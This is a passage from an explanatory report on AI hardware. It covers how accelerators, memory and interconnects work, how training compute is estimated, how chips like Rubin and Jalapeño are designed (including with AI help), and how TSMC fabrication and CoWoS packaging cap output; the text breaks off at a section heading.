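# How AI hardware supply and design limit the pace and safety of AI development

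## What AI hardware is and how its limits are measured

AI hardware is the equipment on which developers train and run AI systems. It consists of specialised processors, their memory, the networks that connect them, and the buildings and power supplies that support them. The central component is the accelerator, or AI chip, a processor built for the matrix arithmetic that AI models depend on. Leading examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. A few companies design accelerators, but one company, TSMC, manufactures almost all the leading designs, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI (updated November 2026). TSMC's plants are mostly in Taiwan.

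In AI, "compute" means the amount of calculation a developer has available or uses. More compute has generally allowed larger models and more research, and leaders at most of the big AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. Compute comes from physical chips, which outsiders can count and governments can regulate. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Compute is hard to measure, however, because a chip that is fast at one job may be slow at another.

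### The path of one calculation

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then multiplies that list by one table of weights after another to predict the next token. Nearly all of this computation is multiplication and addition.

The weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes how a TPU, Google's AI chip, uses them. First the chip copies a block of weights and a block of token data from HBM into a small memory on the processor. Both blocks then flow into the matrix unit, a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers on most TPUs, where each multiplier adds its product to the running sum from its neighbour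 and passes the total along. The results go back to HBM. These stages overlap, so the chip copies the next block while the grid works on the current one. If the copying falls behind, the grid sits idle. The on-chip memory can feed the grid about 22 times faster than HBM can, but it is far too small to hold a large model.

HBM capacity is limited too. Nvidia lists 288 gigabytes of it for each of its current Rubin GPUs. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least seven of these chips just to hold its weights. Developers therefore split models across chips, which exchange partial results over the interconnect, the links between chips, servers and buildings. The rate drops as data travels farther from the chip. A Rubin GPU exchanges data with its own memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, with the other GPUs in its rack at 3, and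 with the network outside the rack at 0.45, about 1/43 of the memory rate.

The smallest working unit is a server, which combines a few accelerators with an ordinary processor, the CPU, that loads data and issues instructions. Google puts four TPUs on a tray. Nvidia's H100, the chip behind the first wave of large language model services, comes in servers of eight, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a reference page from a semiconductor research firm. Servers slot into a rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall. Nvidia designs its newest systems as whole racks, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs wired together as one machine. The processors in the comparable rack of the previous generation draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data centre. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says operators cool AI racks with liquid instead of air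 because of this density.

A cluster is a group of racks on a shared network that can work on a single job. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. A data centre is the building or campus that houses one or more clusters and their cooling and electrical equipment. Sites range from under 50 to over 1,000 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. A whole facility needs 20–50% more power than the computers inside it. For planning, Nvidia assumes about 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 megawatts.

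### Training, experiments and inference

Developers use compute in three ways, the first of which is training. To train a model, software repeatedly predicts tokens in a huge body of text, measures the error and slightly adjusts all the weights. In a large run, thousands of chips each process a different batch of text and then pool their corrections before the next step, so one slow link or failed chip can hold up the rest. Each time a chip reads a block of weights from memory, it uses them on thousands of tokens, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it moves (engineers call this ratio arithmetic intensity). Training therefore depends mainly on the chips' calculating speed and on the network.

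Inference, which means running the finished model, puts a different sort of load on the chips. The model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read all the weights again. How To Scale Your Model uses this to calculate a minimum response time. If a model of 200 billion parameters at two bytes each is spread over 32 TPU v4 chips, each chip holds 12.5 gigabytes of weights. Reading them takes about 10 milliseconds, so one user can receive at most about 100 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token would take less than a twentieth of a millisecond at the chips' peak speed, so the multipliers are idle more than 99% of the time.

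Operators recover much of this waste by serving many users in one batch, so that a single reading of the weights produces a token for each user. Larger batches make tokens cheaper but slower to arrive. Erdil (2025) models this trade-off in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, treating arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and delay as joint constraints because improving one may only leave another as the limit. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, add to the strain because the model's stored record of an agent's long context also occupies HBM. SemiAnalysis describes how operators have to move those records into slower memory or between machines.

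Experiments are the least visible use of computing power. Before a company trains the model it will release, it tests ideas at smaller scale, generates artificial training data and trains models it never publishes. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published accounts when they listed on the stock exchange. The final runs were a minority of spending at all three companies, though the sample is small, the error bars are wide, and the MiniMax figure drops to about 12% without Hailuo, a family of models whose training cost is uncertain.

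Experiments also use chips less efficiently, because hardware sits idle between runs, after failed jobs and during debugging. Reinforcement learning further blurs the distinction between training and inference. The model trains by generating many attempts at a task and learning from those that score well, so much of the work is inference and places the same demands on memory.

Inference for customers competes with research for the same machines. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still accounted for about a tenth of research spending that year, they used only about a twentieth of the company's compute budget. A developer short of chips may therefore still be able to train its next big model by running fewer experiments or serving fewer customers.

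### Counting operations

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, on decimal numbers. The total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

Manufacturers advertise peak speed, the rate at which a chip would calculate if data always arrived on time. The peak depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, and AI developers have moved from 32 bits towards 8 and even 4. A Rubin GPU reaches 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers and 35 × 10^15 with 4-bit numbers, so a reader who doesn't know the number format could misjudge its speed by roughly a factor of ten. Nvidia also quotes 50 × 10^15 for 4-bit inference, but that is a "sparse" figure, which assumes the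 chip can skip some operations because the numbers involved are zero.

Real jobs run below a chip's peak speed, and the share of peak speed they achieve is called utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for the main phase of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but weaker memory and interconnect, which lower its utilisation.

With these quantities, anyone who knows the hardware can estimate the size of a training run:

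training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, about the speed of an H100 with 16-bit numbers. Their combined peak is 10^20 FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation they run at 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. A 90-day training run lasts about 7.8 million seconds and would use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At 15% utilisation, the same chips would perform just over 1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

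A second method starts from the model and needs no knowledge of the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the chips use each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. To learn from the error, they work backwards through the model and calculate how the error depends on each parameter and each intermediate result, which takes about 4 more FLOP. Inference involves only the first 2. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only the active ones count in this calculation. The run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be enough to train a model with a trillion active parameters on about 50 trillion tokens.

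Regulators use both methods. The European Commission (2025) sets them out in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, where it calls them "hardware-based" and "architecture-based". PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example of each. In the architecture-based example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which matches the rule of 6. In the hardware-based example, a model trained for 370,000 H100-hours takes 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about one half if the chips ran with 16-bit numbers. *Training compute* (Sayssa, 2025) explains that the Commission presumes a model is general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP, a threshold that the second model exceeds and the first falls just below.

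### The H100-equivalent and what it leaves out

Adding up the world's AI chips requires a common unit, since a 2026 chip may do the work of many older ones. Most of the public figures use the H100-equivalent. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) defines it as a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the accelerators sold up to the start of 2026 added up to more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

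The unit measures only calculation, not memory, as a comparison of four chips shows. The H200 figures are based on SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* and the Institute for Progress, a think tank that describes the chip as essentially an H100 with more memory.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (10^15 operations/s) | H100-equivalents | HBM (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
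| Google TPU v6e | 1.84 | 0.9 | 32 | 1.6 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.98 | 1 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.98 | 1 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 | 8.8 | 288 | 19.2 |

The first three chips count as nearly the same, yet the H200 has more than four times the memory of the TPU v6e and three times the bandwidth. Rubin counts as almost nine H100s with 8-bit numbers but would count as only about four with 16-bit numbers, because Nvidia has devoted more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic.

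Epoch AI acknowledges that converting to H100-equivalents is approximate and works best for training, where calculating speed is usually the bottleneck. For inference the error can be large. SemiAnalysis measured up to 55 times the H100's inference performance on GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs from the generation before Rubin, although the newer chip's peak speed is only about five times the H100's even when it uses 4-bit numbers. That is a best case, and part of it comes from software. A broader index, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2026 to account for memory and the links between chips, also shows a gap in this direction. Epoch AI's *AI chips* pages report that by this index the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Totals in H100-equivalents are therefore a poor guide to how many agents the world's chips could run, though they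 indicate fairly well how much training those chips could support.

### The inputs that must all be present

An AI accelerator is made mainly from processor silicon, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the advanced packaging that joins them. Epoch AI counts these, along with some minor parts and assembly, as the cost of the chip itself. To do useful work, the accelerator also needs a network, electrical power, and a building with cooling. Engineers measure each of these inputs in its own units, and a building's energy efficiency figure can't be converted into a chip's (He, 2025, *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure*).

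A surplus of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another. If manufacturers have silicon for a million accelerators but memory for only 600,000, they can finish only 600,000 until they get more memory. If data centres then have power for only 400,000, the other 200,000 finished chips stay switched off. Epoch AI makes the same point in its overview, writing that chip production "scales only as fast as the slowest link" and that without electricity, expensive chips "just sit in warehouses".

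## How an AI chip is designed, and by which disciplines

An accelerator's design determines how much silicon, memory and power each chip will need. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that designing a new chip costs over $400 million and takes 18–36 months for a team of hundreds of people, who usually start from an existing design. These figures cover the work up to tape-out, when the designers send the finished layout to the factory. Manufacturing and testing typically add about another year.

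### From architecture to volume production

Companies rarely publish their schedules, and the stages overlap, so estimates of how long each stage takes are rough. Architecture comes first and takes about 6 to 12 months. Architects decide how many matrix units and how much memory the chip will have, which number formats it will support, and how it will connect to other chips. They test these choices by running current AI models on a software simulation of the chip.

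Logic design and verification take another 9 to 18 months. Engineers describe the circuits in a specialised language at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies what each circuit does on every tick of the chip's clock. Other engineers write tests to find mistakes, which often takes more work than the design itself because engineers can't fix a circuit after manufacture. Krishna and colleagues estimate that one set of masks, the stencils a factory uses to print the circuit pattern, costs more than $30 million for TSMC's 2-nanometre process. A serious bug can mean buying new masks and waiting months for new chips.

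Physical layout takes 6 to 12 months and overlaps with the logic design. Software translates the RTL into many small standard circuits, places them on the chip and draws the wires between them. Each signal has to arrive within one clock tick, which lasts about 0.6 billionths of a second on a chip running at 1.7 gigahertz. If a wire is too long, the designers move the circuits closer together or go back and rewrite the logic.

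After tape-out, the factory needs roughly four to six months to process the first wafers and join the processors to their memory. Engineers then spend six months or more checking these samples for faults, adjusting speed and power, and running some chips hot for weeks to find parts that would wear out early. Volume production then builds up over several more months.

OpenAI developed its first chip, Jalapeño, unusually quickly, but the schedule still runs about two and a half years from the first hiring to first use, including more than a year after tape-out. OpenAI (2026) announced the inference chip, developed with Broadcom, in June 2026 and reported that it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out, which puts tape-out in late 2025. Samples were running AI models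 in the lab by June 2026, and OpenAI planned to start deployment by the end of the year. *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027.

A choice of architecture therefore fixes what hardware will be available two to four years later, and operators then keep the chips running for years. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI changes over months but hardware takes years, so chip designers have to anticipate workloads that do not exist yet. The big vendors now release new accelerators about once a year, but they do this by working on several generations at once. OpenAI was deep into work on its second chip, and planning a third, before it had deployed the first. If an idea comes too late for one generation, designers have to hold it for the next.

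### The disciplines and their limits

Chip design and the systems around it draw on many kinds of engineering, and progress in each relaxes a different limit.

| Discipline | Main work | Limit it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Computer architecture | Choosing the mix of matrix units, memory and links | Peak speed, and how much of it real jobs can reach |
| Design automation | Writing the software that checks circuits and lays them out | Design time, cost and circuit area |
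| Process engineering | Making smaller and better transistors | Transistors per chip, energy per operation, share of chips that work |
| Packaging | Joining processors and HBM | Silicon and memory per accelerator |
| Photonics | Sending data as light | Distance and energy cost of fast links |
| Power electronics | Converting grid power to the low voltages chips use | Power each chip can draw, and losses on the way |
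| Thermal engineering | Carrying heat away | Power per chip and per rack |
| Compilers and kernels | Translating a model into instructions for the chip | Utilisation |
| Reliability | Detecting, preventing and surviving faults | How long a large job runs without interruption |

These limits interact. If process engineers fit more transistors into the same area and all of them switch at once, the chip may draw more current and give off more heat, which makes the power and thermal engineers' work harder.

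### Matrix units and number formats

Designers give so much of the chip to matrix units because moving data uses far more energy than calculating with it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites figures for an older generation of chips, on which fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory took 1,300–2,600 picojoules and an arithmetic operation took only a few. A grid of multipliers spreads the energy of each fetch over many calculations. In a 128-by-128 grid, each number that enters along one edge passes through 128 multipliers. Doubling the grid's sides gives four times as many multipliers for only twice as many inputs.

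However, large grids suit only large, regular tables. If a table of weights has 130 columns, a grid 128 columns wide needs two passes, and the second uses only two of the grid's columns. On average, about 51% of the columns are used per pass. Model developers avoid this by choosing table dimensions that are multiples of the grid's.

Lower-precision numbers save energy and chip area. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits it handles, so a designer can fit several 4-bit multipliers in the space of one 16-bit multiplier. The usual rule is that halving the number of bits doubles the speed. The H100 follows this rule from 16 to 8 bits but has no faster 4-bit mode. Newer chips depart from it. Rubin speeds up by a factor of 4.4 from 16 to 8 bits and 2 from 8 to 4. Jalapeño's peak speeds, as listed in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, increase by a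 factor of 3.9 from 8 to 4 bits. The speedup at each step depends on which formats the designers favoured.

The difficulty is accuracy, because the common 4-bit format can represent only eight sizes of number: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To cover a wider range, the chip stores a shared multiplier for each small block of numbers (32 in one widely used standard). One very large number can then make the rest of its block inaccurate. Suppose a block contains a value of 100 and many values near 1. With a shared multiplier of 16, it can hold only 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 96, so the 100 becomes 96 and the values near 1 become zero.

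Patel and Singh report such outliers in models above about 6.7 billion parameters, where some intermediate results are around a hundred times larger than the rest, always in the same positions. Engineers have worked around this with methods such as handling those positions at higher precision or rescaling the weights to absorb the large values. Weights are easier to compress than intermediate results. One method reduces the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model to three or four bits each in a few GPU-hours, with little loss of accuracy.

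Low-precision arithmetic is riskier in training than in inference, because training depends on many tiny corrections that rounding can erase. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit arithmetic in 2024, and in 2025 Nvidia researchers reported training a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in 4 bits, with results roughly matching those of an 8-bit version. Developers gain the extra speed of a low-precision format only if the chip supports it, so they and the chip designers have to agree on the format years in advance.

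### General and custom chips

GPUs are more flexible than custom chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. An H100 GPU contains 132 small processors, each with four matrix units and circuits for other arithmetic, and it switches rapidly among thousands of tasks so that some can run while others wait for data. TPUs instead have a few large matrix units and a compiler that plans most data movement in advance, and Trainium is similar. This design saves circuitry and energy, but models with irregular or unfamiliar steps may run badly on it. Patel and Singh conclude that custom chips are better for stable work at very large scale, while GPUs remain the default for other work and bring in about 80% of accelerator revenue.

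Cerebras, a US chip company, goes furthest to avoid moving data. It makes one processor from an entire silicon wafer, which other manufacturers would cut into dozens of chips. Its WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of fast on-chip memory. The weights alone of a trillion-parameter model take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so keeping them all on-chip would need twelve of these wafers. Wafer-scale chips therefore suit users who will pay more for very fast answers.

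OpenAI designed Jalapeño around memory bandwidth, the main limit on generating text. It has 64 processing sections, each paired with its own portion of HBM so that data travels a short distance. Tom's Hardware gives its memory bandwidth as 15.4 terabytes per second at a rated power of 700 watts. Nvidia's GB300, from the generation before Rubin, has about 8 terabytes per second at 1,400 watts. Jalapeño therefore has almost four times the bandwidth per watt, partly because it uses a newer generation of HBM.

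OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on three openly available models. Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput and returned complete answers 1.7 to 3.6 times sooner. On the largest model, Kimi K2.5, it did 1.5 times the work per watt at half the GB300's rated power, so each chip did about three quarters of the work of one GB300. An operator short of electricity would therefore gain a lot from Jalapeño, but one limited to a fixed number of chips would get more work done with the GB300. OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for training, so it still needs Nvidia and other suppliers for that.

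### Software and the advantage of CUDA

A fast chip is of little use without kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on it. Nvidia released its programming platform, CUDA, in 2007, and developers have since built many kernels, libraries and debugging tools for it. Most researchers never write CUDA code themselves, because frameworks such as PyTorch call Nvidia's tuned kernels for them. A rival chip has to be just as easy to use through these frameworks.

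Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia will account for about 91% of the chip mentions it tracks in open AI research papers in 2026. That share reflects what researchers are used to, but it is a poor measure of which chips the largest companies use, because they publish less and have the engineers to support several kinds of chip. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models on TPUs.

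AI may be weakening this advantage by making kernels easier to write. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to get three models that were not in Jalapeño's original plan running at high performance within two months. On selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than versions by human experts. If that holds for other chips and other kinds of work, CUDA's long head start will matter less, though a buyer would still need reliable drivers, networking and support.

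### How chips and models shape each other

Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out the central methods by the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them badly, and the field turned to other approaches. GPUs, developed for video games, later turned out to suit neural networks. Hooker points to a 2012 experiment that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, among other things. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary processor cores and four GPUs.

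The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, fits the argument too. Its predecessors processed text one word after another, which left parallel hardware idle. A transformer processes all the words of a training text at once, as large matrix multiplications. Hardware also shaped its later development. In the original version, each of a model's "attention heads", the parts that draw on earlier text, stores its own record of that text. Newer versions share one record among several heads or compress the record. With a text of 128,000 tokens, the record takes up 68.7 gigabytes for Llama 2 7B, which uses the original method, and 17.2 gigabytes for the slightly larger Llama 3 8B, which shares records among groups of four heads. Patel and Singh attribute this whole sequence of changes to hardware.

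AI models also influence how chips are designed. Nvidia added circuits for transformers to the H100 once these models had become dominant, and OpenAI built Jalapeño around the way its own models run. This makes the lottery harder to escape, since each new chip favours the model designs that already won. Nobody can yet say how much progress has been lost as a result. A rejected design may have been worse anyway, and showing otherwise would require building suitable hardware for it and training it at a scale comparable to today's best models.

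### How far AI now designs chips

Google's AlphaChip was the first well-known case. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues trained a system to place a chip's large blocks, mostly memories, one at a time. The system learned from many attempts, and each complete layout was scored on estimated wire length and crowding. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those that took human experts months. Google has used the method on several generations of TPU. In 2024 it reported that AlphaChip had placed 25 blocks of the Trillium TPU, with wires about 6% shorter than in the human layouts.

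Other researchers dispute that AlphaChip beats existing tools. In 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that commercial software and simulated annealing, a much older search technique, often did better. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, criticised the paper's comparisons and missing data. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied that the San Diego team had skipped the training on earlier chips that the method depends on, and had used far less computing power. *Nature* put a warning on the paper in 2023 and removed the warning the next year after a further review. Google's continued use is good evidence that the method works in its own process. It is still unclear whether the method is better than the best alternative, because outsiders cannot test it on Google's confidential designs.

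AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score the new versions, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve made an important kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1% because the kernel was a small part of the job. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that Google planned to include in a future TPU.

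In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had redesigned circuits in the Jalapeño chip. *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says the standard circuits take up about 13% less area in the chip's vector unit and about 10% less in its matrix unit. One new multiplier was 15% smaller and needed one clock cycle instead of two. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) describes similar work for the chipmaker AMD ("PPA" combines power, performance and area). The 14% is the best result on key blocks, so the gain for the whole GPU may be much smaller. Still, engineers had already optimised those blocks heavily, and OpenAI estimates that its models achieved about a year's usual progress in under five months.

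AI agents can also carry out a small project from start to finish. Design Conductor 2.0, a system from the startup Verkor, produced the architecture, logic, tests and layout of a small inference accelerator in 80 hours from about a page of instructions. The design was for an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire after manufacture, so the agents avoided the cost and risk of making new silicon. They tested the complete system only on texts of 64 tokens because they had few simulation servers. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction? (2026)* finds that agents do better when they describe a circuit in a more general programming language and let established software generate the RTL.

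AI models cannot yet design circuits reliably. *AIChipBench* (2026) asks agents to write twelve accelerator circuits and improve four correct designs. An improved design must be at least 5% faster, take up almost no extra space and pass hidden tests. The best models, Sol 5.6 and Fable 5.1, scored about 25 out of 100. The score multiplies the success rates on the two kinds of task, so a model that succeeded half the time on each would get 25. Engineers can use such a model productively if they check its work and keep only the successes, but they could not yet send its designs to a factory unchecked.

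### Which stages AI can shorten

AI already helps most with tasks whose results software can test quickly: exploring architectures, writing and checking logic, improving layouts and writing kernels. It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to Jalapeño's nine-month schedule. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's experience and close work between its hardware and software teams. Google designed, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months in the mid-2010s without language models, though that chip was much simpler.

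Better design tools do little to shorten the stages after tape-out. Wafers still have to go through the factory step by step, and some tests have a fixed length, such as running chips hot for six weeks. AI can speed up the search for faults in the first samples, but only after those samples have been made. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and 12 to manufacture, test and qualify. If AI made the design work three times faster, the total would fall from 36 months to 20, and no speedup in design alone could bring it below 12.

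Shorter design times would change which chips get built, because architects could commit to a design later and would have to guess less about future models. Better kernels reach users sooner than new chips do, since operators can install them on the chips they already own.

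## How AI chips are made and packaged, and where output is capped

Once an AI chip is designed, a factory must print the design in silicon. TSMC does this for nearly all leading AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns. The processors must then be joined to their memory. This step, called packaging, is cheaper and less well known than printing, but it has delayed AI chips more than once.

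### Printing the processor

The factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive film, project part of the circuit pattern onto the film, and use the pattern to guide where they remove or add material. They repeat this for dozens of layers of transistors and wires. For the most advanced chips, the whole process takes about three months.

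The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Older machines use 193-nanometre light, which is too coarse to print the smallest features in one pass. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and ASML's machines produce it by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each machine costs around $200 million. No other company sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China.

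One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, which limits the size of a processor die (one rectangle of finished circuitry). The industry names its manufacturing processes after lengths, such as 5 or 3 nanometres, although the numbers no longer match any feature on the chip. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. Nvidia's 2025 chips used TSMC's 5-nanometre family, which includes its "4-nanometre" versions, and Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process.

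Few companies can run these processes. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's share of the world's advanced capacity at about 90%. Samsung and Intel have most of the rest.

### Yield

Some dies on every wafer have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. Large dies have lower yields because each is more likely to have a stray particle or a printing error. Nvidia's B200, from the generation before Rubin, has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, close to the maximum die size. Epoch AI estimates that 40–70% of these dies work, most likely 60%, and that a wafer costs about $17,000.

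A wafer has room for about 60 dies of this size. At 60% yield, 36 of them work, which is enough for 18 B200s, each with about $940 of processor silicon. The same wafer would supply 12 GPUs at 40% yield and 21 at 70%. A fab that improves its yield therefore produces more working chips without new machines.

Smaller dies are more likely to be free of defects, which helps too. If defects fall at random and 60% of large dies have none, about 77% of dies half that size would have none (the square root of 0.6). Designers also build in spare circuits so that a die with a few faulty ones can still be sold. The H100's die has 144 small processors, of which Nvidia switches on only 132.

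### Joining processor and memory

TSMC's packaging method is called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC first makes an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with wiring in it. It then bonds the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side onto the interposer. Finally, it mounts the interposer on a substrate, a small board that connects the whole package to the server. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory.

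The original version, CoWoS-S, uses one large silicon interposer. For bigger packages, such as the B200's, TSMC uses CoWoS-L, which embeds small silicon bridges in a cheaper organic layer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*, a design fault cut CoWoS-L yields until Nvidia reportedly changed the chip's top wiring layers and its solder bumps.

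Packaging failures are expensive because they waste good parts. A failed B200 package means losing two processor dies and almost $3,000 of memory, at Epoch AI's estimate of $15 per gigabyte. Such failures are now rare. Epoch AI assumes yields of 95–99% for CoWoS-S and somewhat less for CoWoS-L in 2025. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports yields above 98% in May 2026.

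Epoch AI first estimated that logic dies are made about 16 weeks before shipment and packaged about 8 weeks before. Its later version counts a logic wafer from the day it leaves the fab, about 10 weeks before shipment. Testing and cutting then take one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight weeks. Including the three months in the fab, a chip takes a little over five months to go from blank wafer to shipment, even when every step has spare capacity.

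### From packaging wafers to finished chips

Analysts measure CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, which says little by itself about the number of chips. Epoch AI's method gives the conversion:

finished chips = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Epoch AI estimates the number of packages per wafer by adding up the area of the dies and memory stacks, estimating the size of the interposer, and calculating how many interposers fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. Nvidia's B300, which succeeded the B200, has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each and eight HBM stacks of 11 by 11 millimetres each, for a total of about 2,570 square millimetres. With gaps between the parts, they need an interposer roughly 54 millimetres square, and sixteen of these fit on a wafer.

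Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or 59% of the supply, which puts the total at about 640,000. If TSMC had used all of them for B300s, at a yield of 95%, the result would have been:

640,000 × 16 × 0.95 ≈ 9.7 million chips

The real mix included many smaller chips, so the actual number was higher. About 28 packages like the H100's, with one die and six memory positions, fit on a wafer, so the same calculation gives 17 million chips. Yield matters much less here, since raising it from 95% to 99% would increase output by only 4%.

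AI chip packages are still getting larger. In October 2026 TSMC told investors that it was producing packages the size of five lithography exposures and developing versions the size of nine and fourteen, according to 张's transcript, *台积电法说会*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A wafer holds at most about a dozen of the five-exposure packages, and fewer of the larger ones. TSMC could therefore double its output of CoWoS wafers and produce less than twice as many packages, though each would contain more silicon and memory.

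### Who used the supply in 2025

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value in 2025. They used only about 12% of its advanced logic, meaning wafers from the 3- and 5-nanometre families. Most of the remaining logic went into phones, PCs and networking equipment.

Companies do not publish these shares, so Epoch AI estimated demand and supply separately. To estimate demand, it inferred the number of chips sold from company revenue and analysts' reports, added the stock that Nvidia and AMD were holding, and multiplied by the components in each type of chip. To estimate the supply of logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, or about 400,000 wafers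 at $20,000 each. SemiAnalysis estimated about 385,000. TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI took analysts' year-end figures and assumed steady growth between them. It measured HBM in dollars, using the memory maker Micron's estimate of the whole market.

Each of these steps adds error. Epoch AI had to estimate many chip specifications, and it left out any stock held for Google and Amazon, which probably makes their share look too small. In a later version with revised assumptions about timing and stock, it estimates that AI chips used about 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic. Corrections of this size don't change the main contrast between AI chips' use of nearly all the packaging and memory and their use of only a small part of the logic.

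A chip designer that needs more logic wafers can outbid a phone maker for wafers that TSMC already produces. But there were almost no other customers left to outbid for packaging and HBM, so AI chip production could grow only as fast as the suppliers of those two added capacity.

### How the bottleneck moved

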